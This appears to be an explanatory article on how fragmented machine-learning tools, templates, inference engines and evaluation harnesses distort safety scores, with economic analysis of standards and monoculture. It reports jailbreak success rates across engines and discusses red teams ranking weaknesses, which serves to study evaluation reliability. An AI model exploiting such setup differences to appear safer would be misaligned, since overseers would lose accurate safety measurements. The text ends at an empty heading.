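# Fragmentation of machine-learning tools, architectures and data standards, and its consequences for safety and interoperability

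## The layers of machine-learning software and where they fail to fit together

Fragmentation in machine learning means that many tools, designs or formats exist for the same job but do not work together without extra effort. Interoperability is the ability of separately built software to exchange models, data or results and use them correctly. Both affect AI safety because testers can only measure a language model together with the programs that run it, send it questions and grade its answers, and a change in any of those programs can change the grade.

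One chat model's safety score illustrates how many programs are involved. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, some 32 billion numbers, and run them. The *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, the documentation that comes with the download, reports a safety score of 89.5 out of 100. Ai2 also releases the training data and code, which few developers do, so an outsider can trace most of how that score was produced.

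### From the training cluster to the safety score

The first layer is hardware, the chips that do the arithmetic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training the underlying 32B model on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 graphics processors. AMD's Instinct processors and Google's TPUs are alternatives. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open model whose developers used only AMD chips. Low-level code written for one maker's chips does not run unchanged on another's.

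Frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX form the layer above the chips. They are software libraries for building and training models. Ettinger and colleagues wrote their own training code, OLMo-core, on top of PyTorch. OLMo-core did not yet support the last two training stages (preference tuning and reinforcement learning), so they ran those in a second codebase, Open Instruct. They moved an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, from Open Instruct to OLMo-core, where it ran eight times faster. The move also changed the unit of batch size, the amount of data in each training step, from whole examples to tokens (word fragments). The same batch-size number would therefore have specified a different amount of data in each codebase, even within one laboratory.

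A model's architecture consists of its layers, how they connect and what each computes. Olmo 3.1 32B is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with 64 layers. Transformers rely on attention, a step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. In three of every four Olmo layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens, and in the rest it covers the whole text. Instella-MoE has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for any one token, and designs such as Mamba don't use attention. Software that runs Olmo must reproduce the 4,096-token limit. A program that ignored it would match the original on short prompts but not on long ones, so a quick test with short prompts would not reveal the error.

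A model file stores the trained parameters and a description of the architecture. OLMo-core includes a converter that translates models into the format of Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model definitions. The program llama.cpp has its own file format, GGUF. Facebook and Microsoft launched another format, ONNX, in 2017 as a common format.

A user needs an inference engine, software that runs a trained model, to get answers from the file. vLLM and SGLang run models mostly on servers, and llama.cpp mostly on personal computers. Engines also offer compressed versions of a model that store each parameter with fewer digits. Ai2 suggests an 8-bit version for speed and warns that it is more sensitive to data types, but publishes no separate safety score for it.

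The next layer is the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of text that a chat model receives and fixes the exact layout of markers and text in that string. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) showed three layouts, each used by at least one model at the time. The first puts plain "User" and "Bot" labels before each message. The second encloses each message in a pair of tags that differ by speaker. The third, which OpenAI created under the name ChatML, marks where every message begins and ends and writes the speaker's role as an ordinary word. Olmo 3 follows the ChatML pattern and adds a default system prompt, according to *Ambient LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuning study that adopted its template. Two people who download what is nominally the same model may still send it different text. The sample code on Ai2's own model card feeds the model a bare phrase with no template,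 and Unsloth's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, which accompanies a repackaged copy of the model, advertises "chat template fixes".

An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test questions and scores its answers. Examples include OLMES from Ai2, lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, and HELM from Stanford. Researchers often need several. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) took its instruction-following tests from OLMES, its safety tests from a separate Ai2 tool and its general tests from lm-evaluation-harness. Ettinger and colleagues list OLMES as their evaluation code for Olmo, but the model card links to a repository named OLMo-Eval. Anyone who wants to rerun the safety tests must first work out which of the two to use.

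The 89.5 is a mean over six tests. Ettinger and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the choice of each word is) and averaged three runs. They graded the answers with WildGuard, a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests, WildGuard passed 96.0% of the answers. On WildJailbreak, Olmo refused 60.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 98.8% of the harmless ones, and the average of the two, 79.7, counts toward the score. The team also ran four safety tests that the score leaves out. Averaging all ten would give about 85 (calculated from their published figures, using accuracy for the bias test).

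The last layer is the results file, where a harness records the questions, answers, settings and scores when it finishes. OLMES, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM each lay out this file differently. Most readers never open it and see only the row of scores in the model card.

### How the tools multiplied

The frameworks came first. *AI Frameworks*, a textbook chapter on their history, starts the modern era with Theano, which the University of Montreal released in 2007, and credits it with the computational graph, a description of a model as a network of mathematical operations. Software can use the graph to work out the derivatives that training needs and to send the heavy arithmetic to a graphics processor. Caffe came from Berkeley in 2013, with fast routines for image recognition. Google's TensorFlow (2015) fixed the whole graph before any data passed through it, which made it easier to split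 the work across many machines. Facebook's PyTorch (2016) built the graph while the program ran, which was somewhat slower but let researchers stop the program anywhere and look inside. Microsoft and Amazon also backed frameworks, and Google added a second, JAX, in 2018. New kinds of chips added to the variety, since each worked best with a different way of arranging the computation.

The field then narrowed as active development of Theano, Caffe, Microsoft's CNTK and Amazon's MXNet ended. In *Transformers v5*, Hugging Face dropped support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a library built on JAX, and kept PyTorch as the only underlying framework. The PyTorch Foundation's newsletter *December, 2025* (2025) dates the announcement to that month or shortly before. The decision covers one library, and Hugging Face still works with JAX developers on compatibility, but that library has more than a million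 published models.

Meanwhile, variety grew in the layers above. Hugging Face's *Optimized Inference Deployment*, a course page, introduces three engines that "serve similar purposes" but behave differently. One of them is the company's own. According to Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference*, its maintainers now make only minor fixes and send users to vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or MLX. The choice of engines has still grown. Modular's *choosing the right inference framework*, a vendor's guide, also lists Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and TokenSpeed, a newer engine for agents. Harnesses also multiplied, as did agent platforms, which let a model call tools and work through a task in many steps (LangGraph and AutoGen are examples).

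Some layers are converging. *Chat Templates*, published in the newsletter asimovaddendum, reports that most services accept requests in OpenAI's format, developers describe tools to models in JSON Schema, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is becoming the usual way to connect a model to outside software. It identifies chat templates as the exception.

### One translator per pair, or one common format

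Developers can connect tools that store models differently by writing a translator for each pair of tools, or by agreeing on a common format, called an intermediate representation, that every tool translates to or from.

Khronos' *Machine Learning’s Fragmentation Problem* (2017) sets out the trouble with pairs. Khronos is the industry consortium behind the OpenGL graphics standard. Before moving a model, a developer had to find out whether a translator for that particular pair existed, and if none did, write one. The next release of the framework might then change how it represented models, and the work started again. With *F* frameworks and *R* runtimes (the engines or devices that run a trained model), the number of translators is

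*F* × *R*

and with a common format, which needs one adapter per tool, it is

*F* + *R*.

Connecting ten frameworks directly to eight runtimes takes 80 translators, one for each pair. Connecting them through a shared format takes 18 adapters, one for each framework and each runtime. Adding an eleventh framework takes eight more translators or one more adapter, and when an existing framework changes its representation, somebody has to repair eight translators or one adapter. For *F* frameworks and *R* runtimes, the shared format saves (*F* − 1)(*R* − 1) − 1 programs, here 9 × 7 − 1 = 62. It saves none if there is only one framework or one runtime, since one framework and eight runtimes, for example, need eight translators or nine adapters.

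Convergence on PyTorch weakened the case for a neutral format between frameworks and runtimes. Khronos had proposed one, the Neural Network Exchange Format, as a "neural-net pdf". It ratified the standard in 2018, and the latest release dates from February 2022. Today a library serves as the hub instead. Hugging Face's *Transformers* describes the company's library as "the pivot across frameworks". Developers define an architecture there once, and most training tools and inference engines build on that definition, so a mistake in it can reach all of them.

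A common format reduces the number of adapters, but it must express everything that every tool can do. Suppose a format has no field for Olmo's rule that some layers look back only 4,096 tokens. The adapter's author can make the export stop with an error, rebuild the rule from simpler operations that run more slowly, or omit the rule and produce a file that loads but computes something else. If the format's maintainers add the missing field, all eight runtimes must implement it before the file works everywhere. Each adapter therefore has more to cover, and the standard tends to lag behind the newest designs. A format also cannot supply a function that the receiving tool lacks. Khronos acknowledged this and left whoever decides on the move to judge whether the receiving tool has the necessary functions.

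Hugging Face considered a standard layout for chat templates and called it "an excellent idea" that came too late, because developers had already trained important models on incompatible layouts. It also did not want to rule out uses that nobody had thought of yet. As a compromise, it standardized how developers describe their layouts. Each model's files now include a small program, written in the Jinja templating language, that turns a list of messages into the right string. This works only if the engine supports Jinja and uses it, so Unsloth tells users to start llama.cpp with a special option.

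### Three kinds of mismatch

A mismatch between two layers has one of three results, some far more harmful than others.

A *visible failure* stops the software with an error. For example, Transformers supports Olmo 3 only from version 4.57.0, so earlier versions cannot load the model.

A *silent difference* lets the software run but changes the result. For example, when a program formats a conversation with another model's chat template, the answers get worse without any warning. Hugging Face called this "a silent error" and considered it especially dangerous because the cause is hard to find.

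An *unrecorded difference* is a setting that affected a result but nobody reported, so others cannot correct for it. For example, a laboratory might publish a model's refusal rate without giving the sampling temperature.

Settings also need to be recorded where people will look for them. On the model card for Olmo 3 32B Think, a sibling model, Ai2 recommends a temperature of 0.6 and states that it evaluated its models that way. The temperature for the safety tests was 0.7, which is given in an appendix more than a hundred pages into the technical report. Someone who relied on the card to repeat those tests would use the wrong value. *Ambient LLMs* gives a fuller record in a few lines and a table, listing the exact revision of OLMES, the version numbers of vLLM, PyTorch, Transformers and Python, the template, and the decoding settings for each task.

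A visible failure only wastes time, but the other two kinds lead people to report false scores, and these are hard to spot on safety tests. If a broken setup makes a model fail at school arithmetic, somebody will notice the low score. But gibberish passes a test like HarmBench, which measures only whether the output is harmful, so a fault can make a model look safer. In the comparison tables of Ettinger and colleagues, K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, scores 99.6 on the harmful half of WildJailbreak and 5.7 on the harmless half. The first score alone would suggest an almost perfectly safe model, but the two together show that it refuses nearly every prompt in that style. It is unclear from the table whether the model or the setup is responsible.

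The score differences that people interpret are also small. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 92.1 for safety after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference tuning and 89.5 in its final form. A developer could take the final 0.6-point gain as evidence that reinforcement learning made the model slightly safer, but only if both evaluations used the same template, engine, temperature and guard model.

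## Arguments for common standards and arguments for variety

If every laboratory used the same chat template, engine, harness and guard model, many of the differences that spoil comparisons between safety scores would disappear. But a fault in any of them would affect every laboratory's results at once. Economists have studied similar choices about products such as telephones and computers since the 1980s, and much of their reasoning applies to machine-learning tools.

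### Network effects and the cost of shared tools

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects, such as a telephone owner being able to call more people, from indirect ones, such as developers writing more programs for a popular computer. PyTorch benefits mostly from indirect effects, through tutorials, answered questions and published models that load without changes.

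In their model a buyer values a product at

*r* + *v*(*y*),

where *r* is its worth to that buyer without any network, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, and *v* rises with *y* by smaller and smaller steps. If two products are compatible, *y* counts the users of both. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool has 90 users and another has 10, and that *v*(*y*) is the square root of *y*. The larger network is worth 9.5 to each user and the smaller one 3.2. Once the tools are compatible, everyone has a network of 100, worth 10. Each user of the small tool gains 6.8, each user of the large tool gains 0.5, and the total gain is about 115. But the large tool's owner no longer has anything extra to offer a newcomer.

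Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would leave people better off overall, while firms with small networks tend to favor it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. In their model, firms as a group also want less compatibility than would be best for society, because part of the benefit goes to customers.

Free software raises a further problem because shared infrastructure is a public good, which people can use whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a well-maintained safety harness costs 100 a year and saves each of ten laboratories 30. The laboratories would save 300 in total, but none would pay 100 to save 30, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Without the shared harness, they duplicate work. If a researcher corrects the way OLMES formats conversations, HELM users don't benefit, and someone working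 with HELM has to find the same error again.

Companies do pay for some shared tools. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell explain why in a summary of MIT research based on case studies and interviews with 23 participants. Large companies fund open-source software to find people to hire, to gain indirect control over what others build, and to make their existing products more valuable. Startups use it to build a community of potential customers. These motives explain the funding of PyTorch well, but they apply less clearly to a safety harness, which has fewer users and may give its sponsor's own models bad scores. OLMES, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM came from a non-profit, a research group and a university respectively, which fits the public-good argument.

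### How a standard comes about

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make products work together, and machine learning has examples of all four. Users can gradually settle on one product, as researchers did with PyTorch. A standards body can negotiate a common standard, as Khronos did for its exchange format. Everyone can follow a leader, as most model services did when they accepted OpenAI's request format. Or developers can leave the products different and write converters between them.

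Economic theory suggests that markets with network effects may tip towards a single standard. In *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, Simcoe and Watson (2019) point out that incompatibility often persists anyway, and study railroad gauges, modems, operating systems, instant messaging and browsers. In machine learning, frameworks have mostly moved towards a single standard, while engines and harnesses have not.

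Part of the explanation, according to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, is that developers first standardize tasks that are self-contained, similar from one project to the next, and tedious. Frameworks automated the calculation of derivatives early because it takes many steps and hardly varies between models, whereas preparing a dataset takes few steps and varies a great deal. Safety testing probably includes both kinds of work, since sending prompts and recording settings are much the same everywhere but deciding what counts as a harmful answer is not. If so, it should be easier to agree on a common way to record results than on a common definition of harm.

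### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

The economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known argument against settling early on a common standard. If each user's choice makes a tool more attractive to the next, a tool that is better at first can shut out one that would have been better later. Suppose tool A is worth 10 to a user, plus 1 for each existing user, and tool B is worth 4, plus 3 for each existing user. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that. The hundredth user gets 109 from A, but would have got 301 from B if everyone had chosen it.

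An industry can also stay with an old standard that its members would rather leave. If all firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they switch. If each is unsure what the others want, each may wait for another to move first. Economists call this excess inertia.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that many supposed network externalities are not market failures, because ownership and contracts can deal with them. In the example above, an owner of tool B could pay the first user slightly more than 6, the second slightly more than 3 and the third almost nothing. Later users would choose B without being paid, and the owner could recover the cost by charging them. This argument works well where a tool has an owner with money and foresight. But many open-source tools have no such owner, and ownership gives one party power over everybody who depends on the tool.

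*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes a form of lock-in that involves hardware. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. Hooker uses examples from early computer science to show how the lottery can make a good idea look like a failure, and argues that specialized chips make it more expensive to try something unusual. Deep learning itself won the lottery because it suited graphics processors. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet was trained on only two of them, while DistBelief, a project from the same year, used tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores.

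*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery double-edged because it speeds up whatever already runs well but may lead the field to neglect other designs, such as text diffusion models, that lack efficient hardware. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind give both sides on the blog Computer Architecture Today. Today's AI chips are built around matrix multiplication, and any problem that a researcher can restate in that form benefits from decades of work on compilers. If everybody improves the same kind of machine, the gains compound and ideas compete on more equal terms. But if the approach has a basic limit, everyone reaches it together, and nobody will have built the hardware for an alternative. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg favor making the successful chips more general, and consider a chip too specialized if it cannot adapt to new approaches.

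Software can have the same effect. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. A quick web search resolves most PyTorch questions. FastDownward is harder to install, and they had to turn to its own forum for most of the errors they looked up. On one job site, they found more than 15,000 advertisements mentioning deep learning, 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning. This matters for safety because some of the neglected methods can give guarantees. Deep learning cannot prove that a program is free of bugs, so engineers who verify flight software use theorem provers, which are closely related to automated planning.

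The interviews can't establish how much of deep learning's lead comes from its tools. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell say it is hard to separate the technology's merits from its engineering support. All of their participants used PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow, so the sample is poorly suited to showing what people outside those frameworks lost. The interviews do contain evidence that a popular tool can widen the range of designs. PyTorch's predecessor Torch let researchers write models as ordinary step-by-step programs, which made it possible to conceive of designs such as Tree-LSTMs, networks that follow the branching structure of a sentence.

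### Shared failure

Suppose an auditor runs three checking tools on a model and each misses a given flaw with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If the misses all come from a part that the three tools share, the probability that all three miss the flaw is 0.1, so running all three catches it no more often than running one.

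Real tools will usually lie somewhere between these cases. Let *c* be the probability that the shared part hides the flaw, and *q* the probability that a tool's own part misses it when the shared part works. All three then miss it with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

With *c* at 0.01 and *q* at about 0.091, each tool still misses one flaw in ten, but all three miss about 1.07% of flaws, more than ten times the figure for independent tools. Adding more tools of the same kind would never bring that rate below 1%. Three tools still miss far fewer flaws than one, but the shared part now accounts for most of the flaws that all three miss.

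Safety tools share many components. Three harnesses may send the same HarmBench questions to a model, load it through the same Transformers definition, apply the template in the same model file and grade the answers with WildGuard. Their scoring code differs, but a faulty template would affect all three, so the number of tools is a poor guide to the number of independent checks. An auditor could measure independence by planting 1,000 known flaws in test models. If each tool missed 100 of them, all three would miss about one of the same flaws if their errors were independent, and 100 if their errors were fully shared. A result of 11 would match the example with a 1% shared fault.

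Variety has a drawback too. If ten laboratories put their money into one checker and cut its miss rate to 0.0005, it would do better than the three independent tools. The case for variety depends on how much accuracy the laboratories give up to get it.

### Why a more accurate shared tool can make a group worse off

A shared tool can do harm even when it works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this in a model of hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same value to both firms, but neither firm can observe that value directly. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the human evaluators make independent errors. The firms then choose in random order,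 and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

By the theorem, for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if both used human evaluators. This is because a firm that chooses second from a shared list gets the list's second choice, while an independent evaluator would reassess everyone left.

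The proof is short. Write *U*(A) and *U*(H) for the expected value of the hire when a firm chooses first, using the algorithm or a human. Write *U*(A,H) for the expected value when a firm chooses second with a human evaluator after its rival used the algorithm, and likewise for the other combinations. At some accuracy above the human level, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods:

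*U*(A) + *U*(A,A) = *U*(H) + *U*(A,H).

The left side is also the firms' combined result when both use the algorithm. With two human evaluators, the combined result is *U*(H) + *U*(H,H), which is higher because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, making *U*(H,H) greater than *U*(A,H). If the algorithm is made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but together they still do worse than with human evaluators.

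The theorem needs two conditions. The first, used above, is that a firm choosing second benefits from a weaker rival. The second is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Both conditions hold for three candidates if the errors follow a normal or Laplace distribution, and they always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. They don't always hold elsewhere. With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, sharing a ranking can be an advantage, and under the Plackett-Luce model, sharing one makes no difference.

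The losses in the worked examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms do about 4% worse with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Larger losses are possible, and if a bad hire can cost more than it brings in, the total can fall from positive to negative.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable, however many firms and sources of advice there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss can be unlimited if there is no bound on how badly sources violate the second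 assumption. Kleinberg and his co-authors call the result reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half the best achievable value.

The hiring model closely fits the work of red teams, who attack a machine-learning model to find its weaknesses. If two teams each have time to investigate one suspected weakness and both use the same program to rank their suspicions, the second team works on the program's second choice. With a separate ranking, it might find a weakness that the program ranked too low. The hiring model applies less well to several auditors who all run the same fixed test, because a flaw that one auditor finds is still there for the others to find.

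It also is not an argument against a common file format, because the harm comes from shared judgment, and two teams can exchange data in one format and still rank independently. A common format can even make independence easier, since an auditor can run three different checkers on one file without writing three adapters. The format itself and any code that reads it remain shared. Developers can avoid much of the apparent conflict between standards and variety by sharing the connections between tools and keeping several tools for the judgments.

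### Whether easier integration also speeds up capability work

A format that lets safety researchers load any model also makes it available to everyone else who uses the format. A reader commenting on Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's post gives the example of TRL, a library for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The reader says this technique can benefit safety but can also contribute to dangerous capabilities. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell themselves suggest that doubling the number of open models probably more than doubles the risk of harm, because people can combine the models.

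In reply, the same commenter argued that safety techniques spread more easily when popular libraries include them, and that developers who use them early are more likely to keep using them when models become more dangerous. But this works only if someone adds the techniques to those libraries. The commenter knew of no open-source implementation of one published method for using language models to find other models' failures, even though TRL was already available.

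Another reply is that incompatibility burdens outside evaluators more than the laboratories that develop models. A laboratory works mainly with one set of tools and can pay engineers to connect them, while an evaluator who compares ten laboratories' models has to deal with ten sets. Removing the mismatches should therefore help the evaluator more. The argument is weaker for small companies that build products on many different open models, since they have the evaluator's problem too.

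The balance probably differs by layer. A common record of test settings does little to make models more capable, while a common training library does a great deal. Test harnesses are harder to classify because developers also use test scores to decide what to train next. Neither the post nor the comment measures these effects, so the objection is a reason to choose carefully which layers to standardize, but only a weak reason to leave them all incompatible.

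### Hugging Face and dependence on one owner

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, the shared source of model definitions. Developers adopted it one by one because others had, not because a standards body chose it. The agreement would put both the platform and Transformers under a company that sells most of the world's AI chips.

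*It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that when Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face was still a rumor, the main concern was that Nvidia would favor its own hardware and its CUDA software. A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Delangue approached him about the sale. When Lilly wrote, the deal still needed regulatory approval.

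Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, won't require Nvidia's chips, and will continue to support other makers' hardware. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the platform popular because, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* notes, the company already dominates AI hardware and wants demand to grow. Nvidia can also pay for maintenance that a public good might otherwise lack, and Huang says it could improve safety and model evaluation, among other things.

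Huang's promise covers whether Hugging Face supports other chips, but not how soon or how well. A new model could run on Nvidia hardware on the day of release and on AMD hardware some weeks later without breaking the promise. Evaluators would then tend to test on Nvidia chips, even when people later run the models on other hardware. Before the deal, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell had described how a sponsor can shape a project through its defaults, giving the example of whether Hugging Face would prioritize compatibility with Graphcore's chips or Google's. Nvidia has also published more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face, so it would have a stake in how the platform evaluates them.

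Users could respond by leaving, but they depend more on the hub than on the code. Anyone can copy an open-source library and continue it under another name. Moving 18 million people and their models is much harder, and each person has little reason to go first.

### Predictions that evidence could check

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell gave a 75% chance that PyTorch and JAX would be two of the three leading deep-learning frameworks outside China in January 2027. They also gave a 70% chance, with no date, that ONNX would become the dominant intermediate representation. The Transformers library has since taken over much of the role they expected for ONNX, which suggests that a widely used library can beat a neutral format.

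The other arguments also lead to predictions, though their proponents did not always spell them out.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common formats save duplicated safety work | Teams test more models with the same staff after adopting one | Teams still write new code for every model |
| Safety infrastructure is a public good | Widely used safety tools lose maintainers when a grant or sponsor leaves | Users regularly pay for upkeep without a main sponsor |
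| Early standards cause lock-in | Unusual architectures wait longer for tools, even when they perform well | Support arrives as quickly for them as for ordinary transformers |
| Shared parts cause shared failure | Several tools miss the same planted flaws far more often than independence predicts | Joint misses are close to the product of the separate miss rates |
| A shared ranking can lower a group's results | Red teams with separate rankings find more serious weaknesses between them | Teams with the shared, more accurate ranking do better |
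| Easier integration mainly helps capability work | New adapters and formats appear mostly in projects that make models more capable | Outside evaluators account for much of the use |
| One owner can steer a common standard | Support for other makers' chips falls further behind Nvidia's after the deal closes | The delay stays the same or shrinks |

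## Experiments that change only the hardware or the inference engine

A researcher can measure how much one layer of software or hardware contributes to a result by changing only that layer. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) changed the chip, running functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and a Google TPU. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed the inference engine, running the same models on five engines and a reference implementation. Changing the chip mostly caused errors and delays, which people notice, whereas changing the engine altered the models' answers without any warning.

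### Moving functions from a GPU to a TPU

Mince and colleagues tested functions individually because a whole program stops at the first function that fails, leaving the later ones untested. They listed every function and class in each framework (2,898 in PyTorch, 2,718 in TensorFlow and 1,091 in JAX) and counted how often each appeared in a large collection of Python files from GitHub. From each framework they took the 20 most used functions, plus five at random from each tenth of the usage ranking. After removing duplicates and functions they could not sensibly test, they had 63 from PyTorch, 65 from TensorFlow and 63 from JAX. Where possible they used the framework's own tests, edited by hand so that everything ran on one device. They mainly compared a T4 GPU with a v3-8 TPU.

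| Framework | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12 | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow 2.11 | 22% | 29% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 2% | 3% |

These figures include partial failures, in which a function passed only some of its tests. Of PyTorch's 28 failures on the TPU, 11 were complete and 17 partial. With only 63 functions, chance could move the 44% by about 12 points in either direction, but the gap between PyTorch and JAX would still be wide. PyTorch's 20 most used functions did no better, with 46% failing on the TPU. A newer GPU, the A100, gave almost the same failure rates as the T4.

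The most common reason for failure was that nobody had written a version of the operation for that chip. Google designed JAX around XLA, the compiler that turns operations into machine code for TPUs, while PyTorch's support for XLA came later, in a separate library. Mince and colleagues call this a "first class citizen effect".

Most of these are visible failures, but some of the differences in the study were silent. A PyTorch array on a TPU could be labeled as 64-bit while storing its numbers in 32 bits. About a fifth of the TPU failures in PyTorch and TensorFlow occurred because the chip's lower-precision number format pushed a result outside the range the test allowed. In a research program without such a test, the calculation would have continued with less accurate numbers.

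Functions that ran on both chips were often slower on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions with usable timings, 35 slowed down more than tenfold. The median slowdown, calculated from the published timings, was 97-fold. The largest was about 6,040-fold, for a sorting function that went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. The median TensorFlow function took 1.9 times as long on the TPU, while the median JAX function took a third as long.

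The timings probably include one-off compilation. XLA compiles an operation the first time it runs on inputs of a given shape and can reuse the compiled version afterwards. Mince and colleagues averaged three runs and waited for the chip to finish before stopping the clock, but they describe no warm-up run, and they name recompilation as one cause of slow TPU results. Compilation could also explain why, in JAX on the GPU, computing square roots took 98 milliseconds and creating a random-number key took 1,485, far longer than the arithmetic should take.

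If compilation takes 900 milliseconds and the operation itself takes 0.2, the first call takes 900.2 milliseconds, but the average over 10,000 calls is only 0.29. A long training run with fixed input shapes would therefore slow down much less than the 6,040-fold figure suggests, and Mince and colleagues warn that short functions differ from normal training. A researcher who keeps changing the input shapes would have to wait for compilation again each time.

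### OpenXLA, StableHLO and Triton

The 2023 failure rates are for software that is now several versions old, so they are not a guide to current support. PyTorch 2.0, released after the version in the study, added a compiler that generates GPU code through Triton, OpenAI's Python-like language for writing GPU routines. Triton supports both AMD and Nvidia chips, so developers can often write one routine for both, although the fastest settings still depend on the chip.

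Google and other companies have also turned XLA into a shared open-source project, OpenXLA. It includes StableHLO, a set of basic operations with defined meanings. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX can translate models into StableHLO, and compilers for different chips can read the result. Like any common format, StableHLO reduces the number of adapters needed.

StableHLO mainly addresses the missing implementations that caused most failures in the study. A chip that supports its operations can run any framework function that translates into them. But StableHLO does not guarantee identical numbers, because the specification lets each implementation choose the order in which it adds a list of numbers, and in computer arithmetic the order can change the total. Mince and colleagues published their tests, so other researchers could use them to measure how far support has improved.

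### The same models on different engines

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy (another engine for servers) and Ollama (a popular program for running models on a personal computer). They used Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, two ordinary Qwen3 models and two reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The largest differences appeared in one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which DeepSeek made by training a small Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1.

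The four benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). Every model ran with 16-bit parameters on one Nvidia H100, one prompt at a time. Pape and colleagues applied each model's chat template themselves so that all the engines would receive the same text. To remove the randomness of sampling, they used greedy decoding, in which the engine always picks the token with the highest score. They averaged each configuration's results over twelve random seeds.

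| Engine | DeepSeek, GSM8K accuracy | Llama, GSM8K accuracy | DeepSeek, successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 84.23% | 48.9% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 84.15% | 48.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 84.53% | 47.3% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 74.30% | 42.9% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 84.23% | 47.1% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 83.85% | 51.8% |

DeepSeek's model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on Transformers, a net loss of 219 correct answers. The two gave different final answers on 361 questions (27.37%). Some of those changes turned a wrong answer into a right one or into another wrong one, and these do not show up in an average score. Ollama also cut the model's reasoning short, and on GPQA its outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than those from Transformers.

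The gap on GSM8K persisted through several changes to the setup. It was 16.8 points with four prompts at a time on the engines that allowed it, 16.3 with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and 17.2 on a different Nvidia GPU, the L40. Changing only the GPU, from the H100 to the L40, moved no engine's GSM8K score by more than one point for either model in the table.

### Jailbreak results

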